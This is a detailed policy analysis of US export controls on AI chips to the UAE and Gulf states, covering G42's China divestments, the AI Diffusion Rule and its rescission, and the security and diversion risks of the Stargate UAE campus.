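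The table compares the options for a stake in ByteDance. It assumes that the shares moved to Lunate's side of Sheikh Tahnoon's business interests, as Bloomberg's account implies.

| | G42 keeps the shares | The shares move to Lunate | An unrelated buyer takes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft gains, through G42, if the shares rise | Yes | No | No |
| Sheikh Tahnoon's companies gain if the shares rise | Yes | Yes | No |
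| Brad Smith, as a G42 director, can ask about them | Yes | Probably not | No |
| ByteDance keeps the money originally invested | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After the transfer, G42 no longer managed a stake in ByteDance, which might want to rent the American chips G42 was seeking, and its staff had one less reason to deal with the Chinese company. If the US government had asked only for that separation, G42 complied. Bloomberg reported that it was not clear what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets, so people outside the talks cannot tell whether the transfer broke the 2023 understanding between G42 and BIS.

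But Sheikh Tahnoon still chaired G42, and his companies would still profit if ByteDance did well. Moving the shares from one of his firms to another did nothing to address any US government concern that G42's chairman had reasons to favour Chinese companies. Microsoft can also no longer see what happens to the shares, because Smith has a seat on G42's board but no known role at Lunate. CSIS's description of the transfer as "more of a reorganization than true divestment" seems right.

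Some of the other criticism is weaker. CSIS pointed out that Lunate advertised a fund with large holdings in Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi, but that was an exchange-traded fund, which anyone can buy through a broker. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report on the Trump family's dealings with the UAE, says press reporting suggests that G42 tried to "obfuscate" its ties by moving the holdings. Bloomberg reported the move and the questions it raised, but did not report that anyone intended to hide anything.

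Gallagher had argued that any investment in China helps to fund the Communist Party's military build-up and surveillance. Even a sale to an unrelated buyer would not have met that objection, because the new owner pays the old one and the Chinese company keeps its capital. The shares also did not affect whether G42 needed a licence, because BIS considers whether a chip buyer has a Chinese parent, not whether it owns shares in Chinese companies. The demand to sell rested on officials' discretion over licences, which may be why its terms were so vague.

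### Offices, researchers and staff

G42 promised least about people and research. Xiao said in the February interview that, with its investments gone, the company had "no need anymore for any physical China presence". That implied closing the Shanghai and Beijing subsidiaries, but no public account confirms that it closed them. G42's January statement covered dealings with Chinese companies and did not mention universities, joint research or recruitment.

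These links are also the hardest to define. A company cannot prove that an engineer no longer talks to former colleagues the way it can show an inspector that it has removed servers from a rack. A Chinese background is not evidence of disloyalty. Xiao had given up US citizenship to become an Emirati, and Global Times complained that some US officials had held his ethnicity against him.

In their July 2024 letter to Sullivan, the chairmen of the House Select Committee on the CCP and the Foreign Affairs Committee said that G42 and its affiliates still "maintain active ties" to entities linked to China, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. This is the most serious public allegation about G42's conduct after the Microsoft deal, but the letter contains no names, dates or evidence. Five days later, a briefing paper from the Select Committee, *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership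 EXPLAINED* (2024), noted that G42 had announced it had cut ties with "some problematic Chinese entities".

The committee's staff planned to question G42 in person that month. A committee spokesperson told Alper of Reuters that the UAE's ambassador to Washington "personally intervened" to stop the meetings and cited the letter to Sullivan. The embassy blamed a miscommunication and said it had learned of the trip only shortly before the staff were due to arrive. Saudi officials met the same delegation and were "very eager" to do so. A few months later, the UAE embassy helped arrange the CSIS group's interviews, though a congressional committee would presumably have asked harder questions.

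### The missile software report

The most serious claim about G42 and Huawei became public in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on intelligence that US agencies had obtained in 2022. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two sources told the Financial Times that G42 technology had gone to Huawei. Two said China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles, and two said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight. The pairs of sources may overlap. The report left it unclear whether G42 knew that China's military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

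The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025) quotes G42 as calling the claims "false and defamatory allegations". The Biden administration evidently took the intelligence seriously. White House officials told Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE had to choose between the United States and China on AI, and Raimondo reportedly gave senior Emiratis a "one strike and you're out" warning.

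The alleged transfer took place in 2022 or earlier, before G42's December 2023 promise on hardware and the 2024 Microsoft contract. Even if the report is accurate, it does not show that G42 broke either commitment. But it would cast doubt on G42's January 2024 denial of connections to China's military industry, and possibly on its claim that in 2022 it stopped engaging with Chinese companies on advanced technology.

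No government has confirmed the report. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, called it unconfirmed but urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Senate Banking Democrats later wrote that US intelligence had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology". The accounts by Middle East Eye and The Week do not say the technology was American, and US export rules would be much less likely to cover software G42 had developed itself.

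### Humain's promise

Saudi Arabia's Humain was waiting for chips when it promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (29 October 2025) that this promise was among the detailed guarantees Humain had given US officials. "In our case, I will never do that," he said of buying from Huawei.

Nothing public shows that Humain's promise is binding. Neither Humain nor the US government has published the guarantees, and Amin did not say what would happen if the company broke them. BIS could have made the promise a licence condition, in which case buying from Huawei would be a violation. If Humain made the statement to obtain a licence, it would have to tell BIS about any material change. Otherwise the only penalty would be trouble getting its next licence, which may be enough to deter a company that wants many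 more chips.

The promise, as Amin described it, is also limited to what Humain buys. It would not stop Humain from renting computing power to a Chinese customer, and it does not apply to other Saudi companies. As a start-up, Humain presumably had little Huawei equipment to replace, so the promise would have cost it much less than G42's did.

### Huawei in the rest of the country

In February 2024, while G42 was removing Huawei equipment, the state-owned Emirati telecoms group e& signed a new agreement with Huawei to work on energy-efficient networks and infrastructure, including data centres, according to CSIS. That October e& announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. CSIS also reported that e& owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and that G42 owned the rest. CSIS could not establish whether Huawei's work for e& would affect American-run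 data centres.

The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent built data centres and supplied telecoms networks across the Gulf, much of which still operates. A G42 data centre could have no Chinese equipment inside and still send its traffic over a network that Huawei helped to build. Encryption should protect the contents, but the network's operator could still see how much data moved and where it went.

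Emirati officials acknowledged these limits. One told CSIS that decoupling from China was right for sensitive work with the United States, "in that isolated part of our economy", while another called a complete break "anathema". A third complained that US rules were clear about individual companies but didn't set out a plan for the country as a whole, so the Emirati government hesitated to go further. That criticism is fair, because the US government rewarded G42 for dropping Huawei but offered e& no comparable incentive.

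A company's promise has even less effect on the armed forces. The Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024, three months after the Microsoft deal. *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*, a Middle East Eye article, cites two former US officials who said American intelligence had concluded around 2020 that Chinese military personnel were at a base in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had refused the Americans access to part of the site. The officials would not explain how the US had reached its conclusion, and the Emirati and Chinese embassies did not respond. It is unclear whether any Chinese personnel are still there.

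None of this breaches G42's commitments, because the UAE government, not G42, commands the air force. But G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. If the UAE wanted to share something with China, he could ask the company to help, and G42's promises about suppliers and shares would not cover that request.

The US government could have asked the UAE itself for commitments on China when it eased export controls on the country in July 2026. But according to Just Security, the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and "offered no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia".

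## The 2024 and 2025 rules that would have favoured US cloud companies everywhere

In the autumn of 2024, soon after it approved Microsoft's licence for the UAE, BIS began to issue general rules for data centres abroad. The rules put security terms comparable to those in Microsoft's private contract with G42 into public regulations, which any company could read before applying. They also made it easier for American cloud companies to bring chips into the Gulf than for Gulf companies to obtain their own. The Trump administration stopped the main rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it.

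### One approval for a whole data centre

On 2 October 2024 BIS extended its Validated End User programme, which already covered trusted companies in China and India, to data centres in most other countries where AI chip exports required a licence. Paul Weiss' *US Government Eases Export Control Restrictions for AI Chips* (2024) explains that an approved data centre could receive chips under a general authorisation instead of individual licences. An operator that expected many shipments would have waited for approval once instead of repeatedly.

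The application was demanding. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), an operator had to give BIS:

- a description of the physical security at each site and the rules on which employees could enter or log in
- a cybersecurity plan covering US government standards, activity logs, staff vetting and the handling of incidents
- a list of current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and an account of how much computing different uses needed
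- details of any business with companies on US sanctions or export blacklists, and a plan to keep banned suppliers out

Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would judge the application and consider whether the host government had given assurances about how the chips would be used. The operator also had to accept on-site reviews. Once approved, it had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, its customers and how those customers used the computing power. Nobody has disclosed a reporting requirement this detailed in Microsoft's 2024 licence.

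In the hypothetical data centre outside Abu Dhabi, BIS would have received the Singapore tenant's name without asking for it. But the report could have arrived more than six months after the tenant did, and this tenant stayed for only two months. BIS would also still have had to identify the tenant's parent company in Shenzhen. The agency expected about ten applications, few enough for officials to examine each one closely.

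### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that varied by country.

Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could generally get chips in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. China, the other D:5 countries and Macau remained almost completely shut out. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number of countries between these two groups at about 120, and they included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Israel and Singapore. The rules depended on where a company was headquartered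 as well as where its data centre was, so a G42 data centre in France would not have qualified for the French exemption.

Chips could reach a middle-group country in several ways, each with its own limit. BIS set most of the limits in total processing performance, which the table converts to H100s at about 15,800 per chip.

| Route into the UAE | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | about 1,700 |
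| Individual licences | 790 million for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
| Individual licences, if the UAE gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion for the whole country | about 100,000 |
| "National" approval, for an operator such as G42 | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, for each company | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| "Universal" approval, for US and allied companies | 7 per cent of the company's own computing power | depends on the company |

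The two kinds of approval were new versions of the Validated End User programme. Companies with universal approval could put at most a quarter of their AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. Those that were American also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

Suppose an American cloud company owned the equivalent of one million H100s. It would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries. The 7 per cent limit would have allowed it 70,000 in the UAE, 40 per cent more than the 50,000 that all other buyers there could have got in total through ordinary licences over three years. The company's chips would not have counted towards the UAE's national cap, because BIS counted only individually licensed chips. Three companies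 of this size could therefore have installed 210,000 H100-equivalents there without using any of the cap.

Microsoft's licences through September 2025 allow it about 25,800 H100-equivalents in the UAE. To keep these within 7 per cent of its worldwide total, it would have needed about 370,000 H100-equivalents overall.

The allowances did not always favour American companies. By 2027 a Gulf operator with national approval could have held 320,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE, compared with 70,000 for an American company. BIS set these allowances to keep each operator about a year behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models.

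US cloud companies' advantage was mainly in the approval process. One universal approval covered every country outside D:5 and Macau. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days and could not add conditions beyond the published ones. G42 would have needed a separate approval for each country and an arrangement between the UAE and US governments, and BIS could have set extra conditions. G42 would also have had to show it could verify that its chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

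If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. Gulf data centres often split these roles, and this requirement would have made it harder for either company to leave security to the other.

### What the published standards required

BIS listed the security conditions in a supplement to the rule. Data centres had to meet the US government's strictest security baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year and make the results available to BIS. The server area could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

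To guard against theft of the most advanced model weights over a network, BIS required operators to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to them. If someone could extract the full weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of approved functions, such as answering users' questions. Copying one terabyte of weights in six months requires only about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so most useful connections would have needed the restriction.

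The staffing rules resembled the entry ban in Microsoft's 2024 licence but imposed more restrictions based on past employment. Operators had to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

The supplement also turned the US government's vague requests to G42 into written requirements. An approved company had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese AI chips, advanced Chinese networking equipment, or suppliers that US telecoms regulators had listed as security risks, including Huawei. Even if it was not American, it had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and follow the US limits on investing in Chinese technology. These conditions also applied to parent companies, so G42's parent, Royal Group, would have had to follow them. They probably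 would not have forced anyone to sell the old ByteDance stake, because the investment limits apply to new deals. But moving future investments to another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies would have been a less reliable way around the rules.

The controls on customers were weaker. Without permission, approved companies could not train a closed model using 10^26 or more operations in a middle-group country, or rent out computing for such training to a company based outside the favoured countries. BIS exempted models no more capable than the best one whose weights were public. At full rated speed, 70,000 H100s would reach that threshold in under three weeks, so the ban would have mattered to a large American site in the UAE. The Singapore company's 3,000 H100s would perform only about a sixth of that many operations in two months, so the training ban would not have stopped its work unless that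 work was for a military or another prohibited use.

BIS might not have heard about this tenant either. The 2024 programme required every approved data centre to report its customers and how those customers used the computing. The January 2025 rule required only companies with national approval to report their customers, and no company had to report how the computing was used. American operators still had to keep records for five years and hand them over on request, but BIS would have needed a reason to ask, and it was relying on the operators to check their own customers.

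### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS pointed out that the law behind the export rules calls for regulations that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". It published its limits three years ahead so that companies could plan, and set low national caps partly to push buyers towards the security standards. The standards were the same for every American and allied cloud company. Gulf companies had less certainty, since BIS could add conditions for them.

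Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft all stood to lose sales or room to grow abroad, and all three objected to the rule. Nvidia complained as soon as it came out that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would damage American competitiveness. Oracle warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft had more to gain, because the rule favoured companies like it over Gulf rivals, but in February 2025 Microsoft's Brad Smith asked the new administration to drop the caps on middle-group countries and keep the security standards. His request suggests that the quantity limits bothered the largest cloud companies more than the security requirements did.

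The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU. Ten member states were on the favoured list and 17 were not, although goods move freely among them. This seems a fair criticism of a rule meant to separate reliable partners from risky ones.

The warning about Chinese suppliers was plausible only if they had enough good chips to sell. FDD (2026) reports that China's military kept buying Nvidia chips even as it used more of Huawei's, and attributes the Nvidia purchases to a lack of domestic alternatives for high-end computing. If so, the UAE could not easily have replaced American chips with Chinese ones in 2025, though it might still have wanted to reduce its dependence on the United States over time.

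### A rescission by press release

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of the rule in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to issue a regulation formally rescinding the rule and to replace it later.

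Legally, this was a decision not to enforce the rule rather than a repeal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted at the time that the text of the export regulations remained unchanged because no notice had appeared in the Federal Register. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had published a plan to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule.

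In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the press release was itself a rule and that the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Congress can then vote to disapprove the action as if the agency had submitted it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) took the decision to mean that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) advised that nothing had changed for exporters following the older rules. Both can be right, since a rule can remain law while the agency declines to enforce it.

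The announcement also created confusion about one of those older rules, the 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the same paragraph as its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, some exporters wondered whether the old one still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

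BIS answered a year later with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, which confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centres that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips for the time being. Baker McKenzie points out that BIS did not define "bona fide operator". A data centre that had received chips without the necessary licence might therefore be able to keep running them.

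The announcement left pre-2025 licence requirements unchanged (Mondaq, 2026), so its main effect for the Gulf was a return to individual licences. The national caps no longer limited what the US government could approve, which allowed for proposals such as the reported plan to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year.

### From published standards to private terms

On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on preventing diversion and on the risks of letting Chinese AI models use American chips. FDD argues that the guidance was less effective because it was not binding. But individual licences are binding, and BIS could have copied every standard in the supplement into the licences it later gave for the Gulf. It could also have set stricter standards, such as requiring the customer reports that the rule had stopped requiring from American companies. A licence can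 also address a particular risk that a general rule might miss, such as the ownership of a single buyer.

But outsiders cannot tell whether BIS did any of this. Under the Diffusion Rule, Congress, journalists and rival companies would have known which security requirements an approved data centre in Abu Dhabi had to meet, even without seeing its audit results, and could have objected if BIS accepted less. A company without political connections would also have known how to qualify. In a private negotiation, the US government can relax a security condition in return for something else, and the public may never find out.

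The compliance date never arrived, so there is no evidence of how many companies would have met the written standards or how well BIS would have checked. In practice, licence conditions replaced the standards. Outsiders cannot compare the conditions in Microsoft's September 2025 licences, granted four months after the announcement, with the standards BIS had published in January.

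## The Abu Dhabi campus and the plan to give US companies most of the chips

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus on a 10-square-mile site, and several US companies would help run it. It would be able to draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

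The official terms appear in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments agreed on a framework called the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The UAE committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion" and to controlling access to the technology. The two countries would also work together on know-your-customer checks for the campus's computing power, which the department described as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers".

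That description doesn't specify who approves a cloud provider or what standard the provider has to meet. If Core42, G42's own cloud business, became an approved provider, an Emirati company could use the "reserved" computing power. The description also covers only access to the computing power, not ownership of the chips, so G42 could own every chip on the campus and comply by renting them all to Microsoft.

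### A fifth for G42

Only unnamed sources have given the number of chips. On the day of the unveiling, Malay Mail carried a Reuters story in which two people said the governments had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips a year. The agreement would run from 2025 until at least 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 20 per cent, or 100,000 a year, and US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. The sources said the terms could still change, and one reported growing opposition inside the US government.

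*AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called this a "guaranteed import quota". That was too strong, because the agreement was a draft and exporters still needed a licence for every shipment. In October, a Bloomberg story republished by The Star as *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* described 500,000 chips as the most that the United States planned to approve each year. Bloomberg's sources also said that before Trump's trip, officials had at one point planned to approve only about 100,000 a year for the whole country. G42 alone would get that many under the later draft.

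The draft set a number of chips, so if that number stays fixed, the UAE's computing power grows with each new generation. BIS's January 2025 limits were instead based on total processing performance, so a buyer of faster chips could have fewer of them. One of Reuters' sources said a working group would decide later which chips counted as "advanced". The term could mean Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, or the more powerful Rubin chips that Nvidia planned to sell next.

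The working group would also settle the security requirements. The Commerce Department said that American and Emirati officials would ensure the project met "robust U.S. security standards", according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). The two presidents celebrated the campus before their officials had agreed on how to protect it. This probably weakened the American negotiating position, because the UAE had less reason to accept demanding terms once Trump had publicly backed the project. BIS could still withhold licences until it was satisfied, and for several months it issued none.

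Patel and colleagues supported the deal and set out what the group should ask for:

- checks on any customer renting more than a set amount of computing power
- monitoring and speed limits on every channel through which model weights could leave
- unannounced inspections, and recorded video of the areas in and around each data centre
- background screening and training to guard against disloyal staff
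- US-led teams, paid for by the UAE, that would attack the systems to find weaknesses first

They warned that customer checks often fail in practice. They wrote that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the processors in Huawei's Ascend AI chips because another company, Sophgo, had placed the orders. TSMC had strong legal reasons to avoid supplying Huawei and far fewer customers to check than a cloud company.

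### How many chips the campus would hold

The first gigawatt of the campus is called Stargate UAE, and its first 200 megawatts will use GB300s. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. From this, Reuters calculated in a story carried by Gulf Today that 200 megawatts would run about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, uses almost the same ratio in a January 2026 memo, roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt.

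The chip count is lower if 35,000 GB300s, the number BIS licensed for G42 in November 2025, need about 100 megawatts. That is 2.9 kilowatts per chip instead of TrendForce's 1.9, with about a third of the power left for cooling, storage and other equipment.

| Capacity | Chips at 35,000 per 100 megawatts | Chips at 500,000 per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 350,000 | 500,000 |
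| Whole campus, 5 gigawatts | 1.75 million | 2.5 million |

At 500,000 chips a year, the UAE could fill the whole campus in three and a half to five years. G42's reported fifth of those chips would take just as long to fill Stargate UAE alone. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish Stargate UAE's full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). To meet that schedule, G42 would need a larger share, or an American company would have to own some of the chips.

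*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a profile that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates the computing power of the project's first 200 megawatts at 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly ten times what Microsoft's licences through September 2025 allowed it in the UAE, and about five times what the Diffusion Rule would have let all buyers there obtain through ordinary licences over three years. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in early 2028 and estimates its computing power at about 2 million H100-equivalents. Computing power would rise eightfold while electricity rose fivefold, presumably because the later buildings would hold newer chips.

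### What each company does at Stargate UAE

G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE on 22 May 2025, a week after the campus was announced. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes it as the first site outside the United States for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, and says that the partners worked closely with the US government on the agreement. Information on how the partners divide the work comes mainly from the launch statement on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025).

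| Company | Stated part in the project | What this lets it control |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Builds the site and pays for the buildings | The property, and the chips if it owns them |
| Khazna, G42's data-centre unit | Develops the site | Probably doors, guards, power and cooling |
| Oracle | Operates the cluster with OpenAI | User accounts, logs and the allocation of chips, depending on how the two share the work |
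| OpenAI | Operates the cluster with Oracle and uses it | Its own models and the customers who use them |
| Nvidia | Supplies the GB300 systems | Later deliveries and support |
| Cisco | Supplies network equipment and security | Network security, if it also manages the equipment |
| SoftBank | Partner | No stated operating role |

IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reports that G42 is paying for the buildings. The launch statement does not name an owner for the chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner and OpenAI the user, but notes that reported export agreements could allow G42, Oracle or both to buy chips. Oracle received a licence for UAE projects in October 2025, so ownership may be mixed.

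An American operator's control is strongest over the network. Oracle's staff could run the cluster from an office in Texas and cut off a customer within minutes, whoever owned the building. If the contract allowed it, Oracle could also lock its own server halls, put cameras in them and decide which technicians could enter.

Oracle has less control outside those halls. If Khazna employs the guards and runs the loading bay, Oracle would need Khazna's help to stop someone driving away with a server. Oracle would quickly notice that the server had gone offline, but it would be hard to tell whether the server had been stolen or had broken down until somebody went to check. A building owner can also cut the power or let the police in.

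Contracts offer little protection against the last possibility, that the host government seizes the chips. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, said in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that the United States could limit or withdraw licences, but that the Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers "or even try to seize control of the chips". An American operator could lock its accounts and erase its models before it left, but it could not take 1,400 server cabinets with it. The UAE would then hold a large stock of working hardware, though it would lose American repairs, software support and future chips. Because it plans to buy several hundred thousand more chips, a seizure seems unlikely while the supply continues.

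Remote access looks less worrying at Stargate UAE than at an ordinary cloud site, because OpenAI is the main user and is plainly not a front for a Chinese company. Most outsiders would use OpenAI's finished models rather than rent the chips to train their own. There could be a great many of these users, since OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available across the UAE, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that "every UAE government agency and commercial institution" would be able to connect its data to the most advanced models. OpenAI would have to check these customers itself or rely on Oracle to do so, and the companies have not said how they share that job.

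The theft of model weights is a bigger concern. To serve users from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to keep copies of its models there. Patel and colleagues point out that a finished model fits into a few terabytes, although training it can cost billions of dollars. OpenAI has a stronger commercial reason to protect those files than any inspector does, but it would be doing so in a building owned by a foreign state-backed company.

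### Licences for American companies first

The Trump administration began issuing licences under the framework about four months after the announcement. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) names Oracle among the American customers. Microsoft's September licences were probably part of the same batch, since Microsoft described its licences as the first under Trump and Bloomberg's sources said the same of the approvals they reported. G42 received no licences. The approvals came only after the UAE had planned matching investment in the United States.

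The October licences probably covered tens of thousands of chips, since several billion dollars is too little to buy 500,000. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion, including the buildings, and other estimates suggest that this capacity amounts to about 100,000 chips. The UAE was therefore far behind the reported schedule for 2025.

Even so, some US officials told Bloomberg that the May accord lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions, given the UAE's ties to China. Some also felt that the United States had raised the number of chips fivefold without getting enough in return, particularly on China. The lack of detail matters less for Oracle and Microsoft, which are subject to US courts, than it would for G42. But the conditions in Oracle's licence are not public, and the vague accord gave BIS little to cite when it negotiated with G42.

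David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, defended the deal by saying that the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE would be "owned and operated by American cloud companies". If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, the best-known part of the campus, American cloud companies would operate those chips but not own them.

His claim could still hold for the campus as a whole. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* says Stargate UAE accounts for 20 per cent of the planned campus, the same as G42's reported share of the chips. G42 could own everything in the first gigawatt while American companies owned everything in the other four. But those four gigawatts had no announced tenants. Talal Al Kaissi, the G42 executive who dealt with the Commerce Department, said the company was in "deep discussions" about them with other US hyperscalers, according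 to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) lists Google and Microsoft among the companies in advanced talks, along with the chip designers AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm.

If G42's part of the campus opens years before the American part, Emirati-owned chips could make up most of the campus for a long time, even if everyone keeps to the plan. Neither the Commerce Department's statement nor the reported draft required American companies to have the larger share of the chips at each stage.

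Sacks also thought that diversion would be easy to prevent. According to Patel and colleagues, he told Bloomberg that one need only "send someone to a datacenter and count the server racks". He had a point about GB300s, since each server fills a cabinet that weighs more than a tonne, and one person could count 1,400 of them in a day or two. Patel and colleagues also considered smuggling unlikely. They preferred physical inspection to software that reports a chip's location, because someone with access to the chip can falsify the report. But a rack count would not reveal remote access or the theft of a model.

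The disagreement was partly about how much the United States could demand. Sacks said Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and argued for moving quickly before Huawei won customers. Huawei had offered potential Emirati clients a few thousand of its Ascend 910B chips, an older model, and remote access to better systems in China. Other Trump officials took this small offer as a sign that Huawei had little to sell. Patel and colleagues, who liked the deal, also believed Huawei could not yet supply many chips outside China. If they were right, the United States could have insisted on detailed security terms before announcing the campus.

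### Missiles and the plan to spread out the sites

The negotiators had focused on China, but Iran caused the first physical damage to American data centres in the UAE. After US and Israeli air strikes began a war in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

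In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war. Having US companies run the site was supposed to make the chips safer from China, but it may also have made the site a more attractive target for Iran.

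Six people told Reuters the UAE was quietly revising its plans. Four of them said the 5 gigawatts would probably go to a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering underground sites and might put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. Other ideas included missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling systems. The first phase would continue at the original site with some extra protection.

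Reuters could not establish how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review". That is consistent with what the sources said, because a company can build the first phase on schedule while its government revises the rest. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that state-backed companies had kept building during the fighting after taking steps to protect their workers.

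Spreading out the sites is a sensible defence against missiles, but it makes Sacks's rack count harder. Suppose the hypothetical data centre's 10,000 H100s sit in five buildings of 2,000, and a manager has smuggled 400 out of the fifth. An inspector counts the first building on Monday. The manager then trucks 400 chips, about 50 servers, from there to the fifth building, which the inspector reaches on Friday. The inspector has counted 2,000 chips in each building and reports that none are missing. Checking serial numbers or counting all five buildings on the same day would expose the trick, but either would take more time and people than Sacks's single-visitor count.

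A company with many sites also routinely moves servers between them for repairs or to meet demand, so an inspector who finds a server missing has to establish whether it is in another emirate or another country. Each site also needs its own guards and secure loading bay.

Underground sites would be harder for outsiders to monitor. Epoch AI relies partly on satellite images to judge when Stargate's buildings will be ready, and those images would not show construction inside a mountain. American officials might also have trouble getting in. The UAE has reportedly refused them entry to part of a military base before, and it could have legitimate wartime reasons to keep a data centre's location and layout secret. If commercial AI chips were kept in the same mountain as military computers, an inspector might see only the rooms the armed forces chose to open.

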